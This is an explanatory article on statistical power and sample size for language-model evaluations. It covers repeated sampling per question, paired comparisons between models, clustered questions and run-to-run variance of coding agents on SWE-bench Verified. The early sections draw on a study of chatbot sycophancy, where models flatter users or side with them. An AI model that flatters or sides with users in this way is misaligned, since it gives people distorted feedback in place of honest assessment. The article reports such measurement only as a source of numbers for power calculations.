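# Statistical Power and Sample Size in Evaluations That Sample a Model Repeatedly

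## What sets the number of sampled answers an evaluation needs

An AI evaluation scores a model's answers to a set of questions or tasks. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Many evaluators therefore sample several answers per question and average their scores. The published score is still an estimate, because it would change with new answers or new questions. The size of that variation determines which differences between models the evaluation can detect, and power analysis is the standard way to calculate this before collecting data.

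Below, "question" also covers tasks, and a "sample" is one answer from the model to one question. We write n for the number of questions and K for the number of samples per question.

### From a 7-point difference to 796 answers

Klem and Peters (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to flatter its user or take the user's side, in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They compared four chatbots used through their consumer interfaces with the same models used through the programming interface (API) for developers. For a simple power calculation, they assumed that 50% of answers would be sycophantic in one condition and 57% in the other. With a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%, the power calculation program G*Power gave a sample size of 796 observations per condition.

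The significance level is the probability of concluding that there is a difference when there is none. Power is the probability of detecting a true difference of the stated size, so a power of 80% means missing such a difference one time in five. The standard error connects these two probabilities to the number of answers. It is the standard deviation that the estimate would have across many repetitions of the whole evaluation.

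Suppose an evaluator measures a difference D between two conditions. With enough answers, D follows a bell curve closely. A test at 5% significance reports a difference when D lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone carries D that far only 5% of the time. If the true difference is δ, then D scatters around δ instead of around zero, and it clears the 1.96 line 80% of the time provided that δ lies another 0.84 standard errors beyond the line. The design therefore needs δ to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The standard error is √(V/n), where V is the variance that each unit of data contributes to the difference. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the general sample-size formula:

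n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × V / δ²

Here α is the significance level, β is the probability of a miss, and the two z values are the 1.96 and 0.84 above. The square of their sum is 7.85.

A yes-or-no score with rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.2451 at 57%. The variance of the difference between two independent answers is the sum of their variances, so V = 0.4951. With δ = 0.07, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4951 / 0.0049, or about 793. A more exact calculation sets the significance threshold (the 1.96 term) using the variance under the assumption that the conditions do not differ and share one rate, 53.5%. This gives 795.8, which rounds up to 796.

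The formula squares the difference δ, so small differences take many more answers to detect. Telling 50% from 53.5%, half the original gap, would take about 3,200 answers per condition instead of 793. The standard error has to shrink in proportion to δ, but it shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many answers.

An evaluator whose n is already fixed can solve the formula for δ to get the minimum detectable effect. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide for people who run field experiments, treats this as the key number in deciding whether a study should go ahead as designed. For 1,000 independent answers per condition at rates near 50%, it is about 6.2 percentage points. Smaller true differences can still reach significance, but less often. Klem and Peters may have encountered this when they collected the consumer-interface answers three times and tested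 each round separately against the API. For one measure in Google's Gemini, the gaps were 5.2, 3.0 and 5.2 points, and only the 3.0-point gap was not significant.

The evaluator chooses every input except V, which is a fact about the world, and the conventional choices are less well justified than their wide use suggests. Lakens writes in *Sample Size Justification* that the default of 80% power "lacks a solid justification" and that studies at 90% or 95% would probably be more common if researchers weighed the consequences of missing a real effect. Raising power to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and increases the result of the sycophancy calculation from 793 to about 1,060 answers per condition, a third more.

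The significance level also has to be the one that the analysis will really apply. Here the sycophancy plan looks a little optimistic. Klem and Peters planned at 5%, but they went on to test three kinds of sycophancy in four models, and they corrected for these twelve tests by the Bonferroni method, which amounts to dividing the 5% by twelve. At that stricter level the same 7-point difference takes roughly 1,390 independent answers per condition, against the 1,000 prompts they used. (The shortfall is smaller than it appears, since both conditions used the same prompts, and pairing of this kind usually removes some noise.)

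They also calculated the sample size for a logistic regression with an odds ratio of 1.30 and got 1,839 observations in total. This is nearly equivalent to the first calculation. An odds ratio of 1.30 raises a rate of 50% to 56.5%, and the formula above gives a total of about 1,830 for that difference.

### Why ten answers to one question are not ten pieces of evidence

Both calculations assumed independent observations, as Klem and Peters acknowledge. They call the results approximate planning benchmarks, not exact power calculations for their final analysis. The observations in the final design were not independent, because each prompt went to each consumer interface three times, in a fresh conversation each time. The 1,000 prompts therefore yielded 3,000 answers per model.

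To see what those extra answers are worth, split the variance of a score in two. On question i the model has some true success rate p_i, the average it would reach over endlessly many attempts. This rate differs from question to question, and the variance of the p_i is the between-question variance. Single answers then scatter around p_i, and the average size of that scatter is the within-question variance. The two add up to the variance of one answer to a randomly chosen question, by a theorem known as the law of total variance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this decomposition to language-model evaluations and drew the practical consequence. Averaging K answers to one question divides the within-question part by K. It does nothing to the between-question part, because all K answers share the same p_i. Averaging over n questions divides everything by n. So:

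variance of the mean score = (between + within/K) / n

Miller's worked example assumes that the questions' true success rates, p, are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The between-question variance is then the variance of a uniform distribution, 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The within-question variance is the average of p(1 − p), which is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. They add up to 1/4, the total variance of a yes-or-no score with an average of 50%.

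The between-question share of the total is (1/12) / (1/4) = 1/3. This share has a second reading: it is the correlation between two answers to the same question, and statisticians call it the intraclass correlation, ρ. It allows a translation of repeated answers into independent ones. Compared with nK independent answers, nK answers in groups of K have a variance larger by the factor 1 + (K − 1)ρ, the design effect, and so they are worth

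nK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With 100 questions, 10 answers each and ρ = 1/3, the design effect is 4, and the 1,000 answers are worth 250. The variance formula agrees: (1/12 + 1/60) / 100 = 0.001, which is exactly the variance of a proportion from 250 independent answers at a rate of 50%. However large K becomes, the total cannot exceed n/ρ, here 300. Field researchers know the problem from surveys, where neighbours resemble one another and interviewing a whole village does not yield as many separate opinions as it has inhabitants. J-PAL uses the same design effect to size studies that sample whole villages or schools.

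Treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points when it should be 3.2. Miller warns against pooling the answers in this way. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) gives the same advice for agents that attempt each task several times, and recommends averaging within each task first and then computing the variance across the task averages.

Success rates on real benchmarks can be far from evenly spread. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the intraclass correlation for 16 models on 99 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, with five runs per problem. After they excluded two models with irregular settings, the values ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. At the median, the design effect for five runs is about 4, so a model's 495 runs provide as much information as about 125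 independent ones, only slightly more than the 99 from running each problem once. The extra runs add little because, on average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The researchers note that they used a low sampling temperature (0.3), the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. The correlation would probably be lower at higher temperatures, or on a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty.

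The sycophancy study does not report ρ, but its results also allow a rough estimate. If a model's true rate on a prompt is p, three answers all agree with probability 1 − 3p(1 − p), so dividing the share of prompts with any disagreement by three estimates the within-question variance. For "indirectness", the softening of criticism that the user deserves, all three answers agreed on 66.5% of prompts, which gives a within-question variance of about 0.112. The total variance implied by the four models' rates averages 0.197, so ρ is about 0.43, and a model's 3,000 answers give about as much precision as 1,600 independent ones. For moral sycophancy, where the model sides with whichever party to a quarrel is telling the story, all three answers agreed 91.4% of the time. This makes ρ about 0.87, and 3,000 answers give about as much precision as 1,100 independent ones.

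However, frequent unanimity doesn't always mean a high ρ. Sampled answers agreed on whether to validate the user's feelings 87.5% of the time, but ρ for validation is only about 0.42. Roughly 90% or more of the answers were validating, so three answers would often agree even if the prompt made no difference.

The assumption of independence did little harm to the study, because Klem and Peters collected 1,000 different prompts, more than the planned 796 observations even without counting repeats, and analysed the results with a regression that groups answers by prompt. It would have mattered more if they had reached 796 by repeating prompts. With 266 prompts in each condition, three answers to each prompt, and no prompts shared between conditions, the 798 answers per condition would have carried about as much information on indirectness as 430 independent answers. The minimum detectable effect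 would then have been 9.5 points instead of 7.

Estimating within-question and between-question variance separately requires at least two answers per question. For yes-or-no scores, let K be the number of answers sampled per question and q the observed success rate on one question. The average of q(1 − q) over all questions, multiplied by K/(K − 1), estimates the within-question variance. Subtracting this estimate divided by K from the variance of the q values gives the between-question variance. The subtraction removes the variation in q that comes from sampling only K answers. With K = 1, the evaluator can estimate only the sum of the two variances and cannot tell whether sampling more answers per question would help.

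Setting the temperature to zero reduces the within-question variance by making the model answer more or less the same way every time, but Miller advises against it unless the goal is to study the model at temperature zero. In his example, a true-or-false test where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, temperature zero rounds each rate to 0 or 1. This eliminates the within-question variance but triples the between-question variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the score is exactly as noisy as before, and sampling more answers per question no longer reduces the noise.

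### These questions, or questions like them

So far the between-question variance has counted as noise. Whether it should depends on what the score is a score of.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with no within-question variance. Out of 100 true-or-false questions, model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52, and both would give the same answers every time. B is certainly better by two on these 100 questions. But if they are drawn from a large stock of similar questions, another draw could easily have favoured A, because the number A gets right has a standard deviation of 5 from one draw to the next. A lead of two is therefore almost no evidence that B is better on the whole stock.

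*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) centers on this distinction. The report, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, separates "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. We call these the fixed-benchmark target and the population target. For the population target, both parts of the variance count, so the formula above applies unchanged. For the fixed-benchmark target, the between-question part drops out because a repeat of the evaluation would use the same questions with the same p_i, leaving a variance of within/(nK).

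For Miller's even spread of success rates and 100 questions, the two targets give these standard errors:

| Answers per question (K) | Total answers | Worth in independent answers (population target) | Standard error, population target | Standard error, fixed-benchmark target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 5.0 points | 4.1 points |
| 2 | 200 | 150 | 4.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 4 | 400 | 200 | 3.5 points | 2.0 points |
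| 10 | 1,000 | 250 | 3.2 points | 1.3 points |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 300 | 2.9 points | 0 |

At K = 10, treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a pooled standard error of 1.6 points, which is too small for the population and too large for the fixed benchmark. Zhou and colleagues found larger errors in the same directions in real data. Their pooled intervals were about half as wide as they should be for the population and about twice as wide as they should be for the fixed benchmark. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the pooled 95% interval spanned 8.6 points, while the correct intervals spanned 18.2 points for the population and 4.1 for the fixed benchmark. In their simulations, pooled 95% intervals contained the population score only 60% to 72% of the time.

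A related mismatch occurs when an evaluator takes the most common shortcut and calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n. According to NIST's *New Report*, the page that introduces AI 800-3, this standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but makes the intervals for benchmark accuracy too wide. AI 800-3 uses data from 22 models on three benchmarks. On one of these, the science test GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim that one model is "significantly better" is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator specifies which accuracy was compared.

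Average scores can be similar even when the variation within and between questions differs. In NIST's analysis, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one of word problems about small tables and the other of judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent across attempts at a given table problem, but their performance varied more from one table problem to another. For the table problems, repeated answers should therefore add less precision about the population of questions than they do for the logic problems. Keller and colleagues estimated this variation with generalized linear mixed models, which are regressions that give each question its own difficulty. This method can also narrow the intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires further assumptions about how difficulty varies.

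The planned number of answers depends heavily on the target. Suppose we again want to detect a 7-point difference between two models, with success rates spread evenly in both and separate questions for each. For the population target, V in the sample-size formula is 2 × (1/12 + 1/(6K)), and n now counts questions per model. With one answer per question, each model needs 801 questions. With ten, each needs only 321 questions but 3,210 answers, and even with unlimited answers each would still need 267 questions. An evaluator with only 100 questions therefore cannot reach 7 points, because the minimum detectable effect stays above 11 points however many answers are sampled. Giving both models the same questions would help by cancelling whatever difficulty the models share. For the fixed-benchmark target, six answers per model to each of the 100 questions are enough.

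The fixed-benchmark target needs far fewer sampled answers than the population target, but researchers disagree about when it is appropriate. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) says its proper uses include reporting a score on a published benchmark and comparing two models on the same problems. The paper reserves the population target for cases where the problems stand in for a wider class of tasks. Wang is much stricter. He accepts a fixed set when the questions themselves are what people care about, as with a driving-theory test whose questions are public, or with famous open problems. On most evaluations, he argues, people care about the ability behind the score, so the analysis must include the noise from the choice of questions.

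Wang's approach seems closer to how people use benchmark results. Hardly anyone who reads that one model beats another on 99 programming problems cares about those particular problems. Targeting the fixed benchmark is defensible if the claim is limited to that benchmark, but claims rarely are. When in doubt, it is safer to plan for the population of problems. Some intervals built for the population remain valid for the fixed benchmark and are only wider than necessary, whereas using intervals built for the fixed benchmark to draw conclusions about the population produces false confidence.

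When the target is a population of questions, the evaluation's questions also have to come from that population, which no choice of n or K can ensure. Klem and Peters drew their 1,000 prompts at random from a larger collection of posts in which Reddit users ask who was at fault in a quarrel, so their standard errors apply to that collection but not to the quarrels people bring to chatbots in general. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent LeetCode problems available instead of drawing at random, and concede that treating these as a sample from a population is an idealisation.

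## Comparing two models on the same questions

An evaluator who gives two models the same questions can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question. A hard question lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels in the difference. The comparison needs fewer questions when more of this effect cancels.

### The paired sample-size formula

On a given question, let x_A be model A's true success rate and x_B model B's. The true gap x_A − x_B is wider on some questions than on others, and Miller writes ω² for its variance:

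ω² = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B)

The covariance is large when both models find the same questions easy and the same questions hard. The evaluator never sees the true gap, only the averages of K_A answers from A and K_B answers from B. With within-question variances σ_A² and σ_B², this adds noise of σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B. The noise has no covariance term, because on a fixed question the two models' answers vary independently. The sum of all these parts is the variance V that one question contributes to the measured difference, so the general sample-size formula becomes

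n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here n counts the shared questions, while δ and the two z values (1.96 and 0.84) are the same as before.

If the two models' true rates have equal variance and correlation r, ω² is 2(1 − r) times the between-question variance. When each model gets separate questions, r is zero. The table shows how many questions each model has to answer, given the 7-point difference and the even spread of success rates from the previous section.

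| Answers per question from each model | Separate questions | Same questions, r = 0.5 | Same questions, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 801 | 668 | 561 |
| 10 | 321 | 187 | 81 |
| Unlimited | 267 | 134 | 27 |

With one answer per question, pairing at r = 0.5 saves only 17% of the questions. With ten answers it saves 42%. Pairing removes the difficulty that the models share and leaves the randomness of their answers untouched, so its benefit stays mostly hidden until repeated sampling has reduced that randomness. (The 27 in the corner is only indicative, since the bell-curve approximation is poor for so few questions.)

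Miller's planning example is designed to detect a 3-point difference, with ω² = 1/9 and no within-question variance. The formula gives 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03², or about 969 questions, and he concludes that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000. That advice is optimistic for most evaluations that sample answers. With the within-question variance of 1/6 that an even spread implies, the evaluation would need 3,876 questions at one answer each, and 1,260 at ten answers each.

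He also makes a slip in deriving 1/9. He assumes an even spread of rates for both models and a correlation of 0.5, which gives ω² = 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12. A correlation of 1/3 would give 1/9. With a correlation of 0.5, the sample size would be 727 questions instead of 969.

His other example uses n = 198 questions, keeps ω² = 1/9, and sets both within-question variances to 1/6. He reports that raising K from 1 to 10 for both models cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The formula gives 13.3 and 7.6, and his values match n = 200 instead. Unlimited answers per question would lower the minimum detectable effect only to 6.6 points, so ten answers achieve most of the possible reduction.

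### One answer per question: McNemar's test

When models A and B each give a single right-or-wrong answer to every question, they can be compared with McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data. The test uses only the discordant questions, those that exactly one of the models gets right. If the models are equally good, each discordant question is equally likely to be one that A gets right or one that B gets right. With b questions that only A gets right and c that only B gets right, the test statistic is (b − c)/√(b + c), and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

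The sample size follows from the share of discordant questions, π_D. The squared score difference is 1 on a discordant question and 0 on any other, so its average is π_D, and subtracting the square of the mean difference gives the variance:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (π_D − δ²) / δ²

This is the paired formula with K = 1. The evaluator can estimate π_D − δ², which equals ω² + σ_A² + σ_B², without estimating the three terms separately.

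The G*Power manual (2020) includes an example with 50 pairs, in which one treatment alone succeeds in 8% of pairs and the other alone in 32%. With π_D = 0.40 and δ = 0.24, the formula yields 47 pairs. The program's exact calculation, which accounts for the number of discordant pairs being unknown in advance, gives a two-sided power of 0.798 for 50 pairs. The formula therefore slightly underestimates the number of pairs that small evaluations need.

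Pairing hardly matters in that example. With success rates of 62% and 86%, it lowers the variance only from 0.356 to 0.342. Language models can succeed and fail on the same questions far more often. Kotawala's *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, includes paired results from public leaderboards. In one pair, the open models Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B scored 82.5% and 82.0% on 10,042 questions from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. Only Gemma was right on 295 questions and only Llama on 249, so they disagreed on about 5%. Detecting a true gap of this size, 0.46 points, would take about 20,000 shared questions, or about 109,000 for each model if the questions were separate.

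The same pair shows that the choice of test can decide whether a borderline result is significant at the 0.05 level. The test statistic is 46/√544 = 1.97, which gives a p-value of 0.049. The exact version of the test, which uses coin-toss probabilities instead of the bell curve, gives 0.054.

### What 100,000 pairs of models have in common

Before the evaluation, π_D and ω² are unknown. Wang, a researcher at Meta, measured the noise in comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks, and found enough regularity to offer a rule of thumb. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as the standard error of one model's own score. For a model with accuracy p, that means

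V ≈ p(1 − p)

The difference between two unrelated sets of answers would have a variance of 2p(1 − p), so pairing typically halves it to p(1 − p). With this rule, an evaluator can use the paired formula without running a pilot. Detecting a 3-point difference near 50% accuracy takes 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.0009, or about 2,180 questions with one answer each. Near 80% accuracy, it takes about 1,400.

Wang explains the rule by assuming that both models have the same true success rate on each question and that these rates follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, a U-shaped curve with most questions near 0 or 1. Half of each model's variance then lies between questions and cancels in the difference. The other half lies within questions, and the two models' halves add up to p(1 − p). Identical rates are an idealisation, but the prediction fits the measured totals well on most benchmarks.

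The rule fails for closely related models because it implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' scores, and theirs can be much higher. Kotawala's data include nine pairs of adjacent models in a top ten on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Four pairs have correlations between 0.45 and 0.58, as the rule predicts, but the other five range from 0.75 to 0.99. For calme-3.2-78b and calme-3.1-78b, which correlate at 0.92, the rule would overstate the required number of questions about sixfold. It seems best to reserve the rule for models from different families and to run a pilot when comparing two versions of one model.

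Pairing gains less than the rule predicts when models score near chance on a guessable test such as MMLU, because their answers then behave more like independent guesses. Wang's data come only from evaluations that score correctness, so the rule may not hold for other kinds of scores, such as ratings of politeness.

### When repeated answers help a comparison

Wang found that in paired comparisons, within-question noise usually exceeds the between-question noise that remains after pairing. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with about 1,000 answers sampled per problem, the between-question standard error was typically less than half the within-question one, so the between-question variance was less than a quarter of the within-question variance. If the between-question variance ω² is exactly a quarter of the within-question variance, V is 5ω² with one answer per question and 2ω²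 with four, so sampling four answers instead of one reduces the required number of questions by 60%.

Repeated answers can be valuable for comparing two models even when they add little to the precision of either model's score. Zhou and colleagues, who studied single scores, found that extra runs on LeetCode problems added little because about 74% of a model's variance lay between problems. If two such models find mostly the same problems difficult, pairing removes most of that 74%, while the 26% within problems remains for each model. Once the models' true success rates correlate above about 0.65, this within-problem variance is larger than the between-problem variance left after pairing.

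Wang illustrates the combined effect with HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, for models near 50% accuracy. His thresholds are the smallest observed differences that would be statistically significant. A true difference of that size would produce a significant result only about half the time, so the last column gives the larger true differences that the same designs detect with 80% power.

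| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Observed difference needed for p < 0.05 | True difference detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 11 points | 15 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points | 3–6 points |

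Pairing and averaging each improve precision by about the same amount, and together they improve it far more than either does alone. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used the unpaired method and gave HumanEval intervals of around 7 points on either side. With intervals that wide, a difference between two models has to exceed about 10 points to be statistically significant, and many of the differences in the report are smaller.

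The gain can be even larger when the two models are nearly the same. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model) on 500 software-repair tasks. The paired between-question standard error was about a sixth of the within-question standard error. With one answer per task, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors from zero. Averaging the scores over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

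To find such opportunities with a pilot, the evaluator has to estimate ω² by subtracting the leftover answer noise, σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B, from the observed variance, as with a single score. The correction matters more in a comparison because ω² is so small. On MATH500 with five answers per question, Wang found that the uncorrected estimate had a relative error of about 70% even with 2,000 questions. Adding questions cannot remove this error, because it comes from having few answers to each question.

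Averaging also makes the comparison about the average quality of a single answer, and Wang gives several cases where that is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose model A answers every question correctly 60% of the time and model B 90% of the time. B looks much better, but if users can sample many answers and take the most common one, both models approach 100%. Or suppose that A succeeds 10% of the time on every question, whereas B always succeeds on half of them and never on the rest. B has the higher average, 50% against 10%, but with a reliable checker and enough attempts, A solves every question and B solves only half. Formal proofs are a realistic example, because a program can verify each attempt.

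Averaging can also make trivial differences statistically significant. If A has a true rate of 60% on each of 100 true-or-false questions and B has 61%, the gap is the same on every question, so ω² is zero. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference is 7 points, but the evaluator can make it as small as they like by sampling more answers. The 1-point difference would then be significant and real, but hardly anyone would care about it. Evaluators should therefore choose δ before collecting data, by judging which differences matter. Wang still recommends averaging for most controlled experiments, such as those on a model's architecture or training method. His cautions mainly concern changes that make a model's answers more or less varied.

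### Why lowering the temperature is a poor substitute

Lowering the temperature can reduce σ_A² and σ_B², but in Miller's earlier example it only moved the noise from within questions to between them. He adds an example in which it also changes the average score. On a true-or-false test where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 across questions, the model averages 67%. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets a question right if that chance is above one half and wrong otherwise, and its average rises to 75%. That score no longer measures the model's performance at its normal temperature. The between-question variance also rises from 1/27 to 3/16, about fivefold.

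Miller's advice against lowering the temperature is less secure in theory for a paired comparison, because between-question variance that both models share cancels. At temperature zero, two models with identical true rates would score identically on every true-or-false question, and the noise in their difference would vanish. Wang compared pairs of real models at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 on CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code. Most of the variance was between questions at 0.2 and within questions at 0.8, but the total was similar. This supports Miller's advice, because the lower temperature barely helped with one answer per question and would have been worse with many. The pattern did not hold when models reasoned step by step, so the evidence is weaker for the way many people now use them.

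Miller endorses one method of eliminating the within-question variance. If the model has to answer immediately with a single token (a word or piece of a word), the evaluator can use the probability that the model assigns to the correct token as the score. This gives the score that unlimited sampling would converge to, but needs only one query. It doesn't work when the model reasons before answering, because the probability of the final answer then depends on the reasoning sampled before it.

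### Questions that come in groups

All the formulas above assume independent questions. Many benchmarks instead ask several questions about one passage, or translate one problem into several languages. If a model misreads the passage, it may get all of its questions wrong. The remedy is a clustered standard error, which takes the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for each pair of questions in the same group:

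SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions i and j in the same group, s_i is the score on question i, and s̄ is the mean score. The products are mostly positive and the standard error grows when scores in a group tend to lie on the same side of the mean, but the products cancel out when the scores are unrelated.

Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on DROP and RACE-H, which test reading comprehension, and on MGSM, which contains the same school math problems in several languages. The last column converts his standard errors into an equivalent number of independent questions.

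| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Worth in independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,040 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,850 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides much less information about a model's average score. An evaluator who ignored the groups would report an interval for DROP only a third as wide as it should be.

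These figures are for single scores. To compare two models, the evaluator applies the same calculation to the differences between their scores, which largely cancels the effect of a passage being hard for both. Differences within a passage remain correlated only to the extent that one model's advantage is concentrated on particular passages. The penalty for a difference can therefore be smaller than DROP's factor of three, but the evaluator needs data on both models to know whether it is.

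To plan a grouped evaluation, Miller replaces ω², σ_A² and σ_B² in the sample-size formula with clustered versions estimated from earlier data. He recommends that a pilot draw whole groups, because a few questions from each passage would not capture how strongly results for questions on the same passage are correlated. If the model answers each question in a separate conversation, the randomness of its answers is independent even within a group, so grouping inflates only ω². Sampling more answers per question does not reduce the contribution of ω² to the variance, so the evaluator needs more passages.

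### How many leaderboard gaps are large enough?

Kotawala used the paired formula to judge existing rankings. For each pair of models, he calculated the number of questions needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power, and called the pair "unresolved" if the benchmark had fewer. He compared five models on four tasks from an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, for a total of 40 comparisons. Eleven were unresolved, including all seven with a gap of 2 points or less and none with a gap above 5 points. Correcting for the 40 comparisons raised the count to 14, as did using a test that allows checking the results after every question. In the MMLU-Pro top ten, 4 of the 9 pairs of adjacent models were unresolved.

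A pair of models can be "unresolved" even when the gap between them is statistically significant. Because the calculation uses the observed gap, a pair counts as resolved only if that gap exceeds 2.80 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. The models ranked eighth and ninth on MMLU-Pro are one of the four unresolved pairs, although their gap of 0.86 points has a p-value of 0.007 and is significant by an ordinary test. The other three gaps are between 0.08 and 0.22 points and are not significant.

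For that reason, the ratio of actual to required questions gives no information beyond the p-value of a finished comparison. Power analysis is more useful when the gap is chosen before the comparison is run. At about 60% accuracy, MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions are enough to detect a difference of about 1.3 points between models whose scores correlate at 0.5, and about 0.6 points at a correlation of 0.9. Adjacent models on a leaderboard often differ by less than that, so the warning against reading much into adjacent ranks is sound, even though the number of unresolved pairs depends on a debatable criterion.

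When Kotawala treated MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as groups, the number of unresolved pairs rose from 4 to 6 of 9. The change was most striking for the pair ranked fourth and fifth, which differ by 6.6 points. Detecting this gap would take 433 questions if subjects were ignored but 13,621 if they were taken into account, which is more than the benchmark has. The intraclass correlation of the score differences is only 0.036, but the design effect multiplies it by nearly the average number of questions per subject, about 859.

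Whether 6 is a better count than 4 depends on the claim. The correction treats the subjects as a random sample from a larger population, much as DROP's passages are a sample of many possible passages. If the claim is about new questions in the same 14 subjects, the differences between subjects are not sampling noise, and a 6.6-point lead over 12,032 questions is solid. If the claim is about knowledge in general, the lead might well shrink or grow with other subjects, and 14 subjects is a small sample to judge from. Kotawala presents the correction as a sensitivity analysis, and other ways of grouping the questions gave between 5 and 9 unresolved pairs.

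His paper is less reliable on other people's methods. It wrongly describes Miller's sample-size formula as unpaired. Miller states that the formula assumes a paired analysis. He derives it from differences on shared questions, and its ω² term includes the covariance between the models. The error could lead an evaluator to apply a discount for pairing that the formula already includes.

Kotawala also warns of a shortcut that gives only half the required sample. It uses Cohen's h, a measure of the gap between two rates that is close to δ/√(p(1 − p)) when the gap is small. The shortcut divides 7.85 by h² and multiplies the result by 1 − ρ, where ρ is now the correlation between the two models' scores. This amounts to using a variance of p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), which omits one model's share of the noise. The difference between two models has a variance of 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). For Gemma and Llama on HellaSwag,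 the shortcut gives about 10,100 questions instead of 20,000, so the benchmark's 10,042 would look almost sufficient.

The warning about the formula is correct, but Kotawala also attributes the halving to common calculators, including G*Power and the R package pwr, when users multiply the output per group by 1 − ρ. Published examples contradict this. In UCLA OARC's *two independent proportions power analysis*, G*Power gives 121 people per group to distinguish 30% from 15%. Dividing 7.85 by h² gives 59, about half as many, so G*Power's figure already includes the noise of both groups. In UVA StatLab's *Proportion tests*, pwr's function for two groups returns 567 per group for 5% against 10% at 90% power, twice the 284 that the shortcut would use before multiplying by 1 − ρ.

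The lower number comes from pwr's function for a single group, which compares one rate with a fixed value. The *pwr vignette* uses it to calculate how many flips are needed to detect that a coin lands heads 65% of the time, and gets 85, which is 7.85/h². An evaluator who uses this function to compare two models will plan half the questions needed. The two-group functions give about 109,000 questions per model for the HellaSwag pair. Multiplying by 1 − 0.815 reduces this to about 20,000, which agrees with McNemar's formula.

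## Repeated runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified

A coding agent works on a task in many steps, reading files, running commands and editing code, and researchers usually let it try each task only once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measures how much an agent's score changes when it repeats the same benchmark. The benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which the agent must fix a reported problem in an open-source program. Automated tests check whether each fix works.

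The researchers paired each of three open models with two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and pass the results back to it. They ran each of the six resulting agents on the full benchmark ten times at the temperature the model's developers suggest and ten times at temperature zero, for a total of 120 runs, or 60,000 task attempts.

### How much the score moves between full runs

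With all settings unchanged, an agent's best and worst full runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. This gap tends to widen with more runs, because ten draws from a normal distribution span about 3.1 standard deviations on average, while two draws span 1.1. The standard deviation is therefore more useful for planning. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across the twelve combinations of agent and temperature, with a median of 1.5. At the median, two full runs of the same agent differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time.

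Scores still varied at temperature zero. The standard deviations ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points, and three of the six exceeded 1.5. Rounding in the model's arithmetic depends on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing at the same time, and a tiny difference can change which word the model chooses. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B produced 93 identical tokens and then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model then looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

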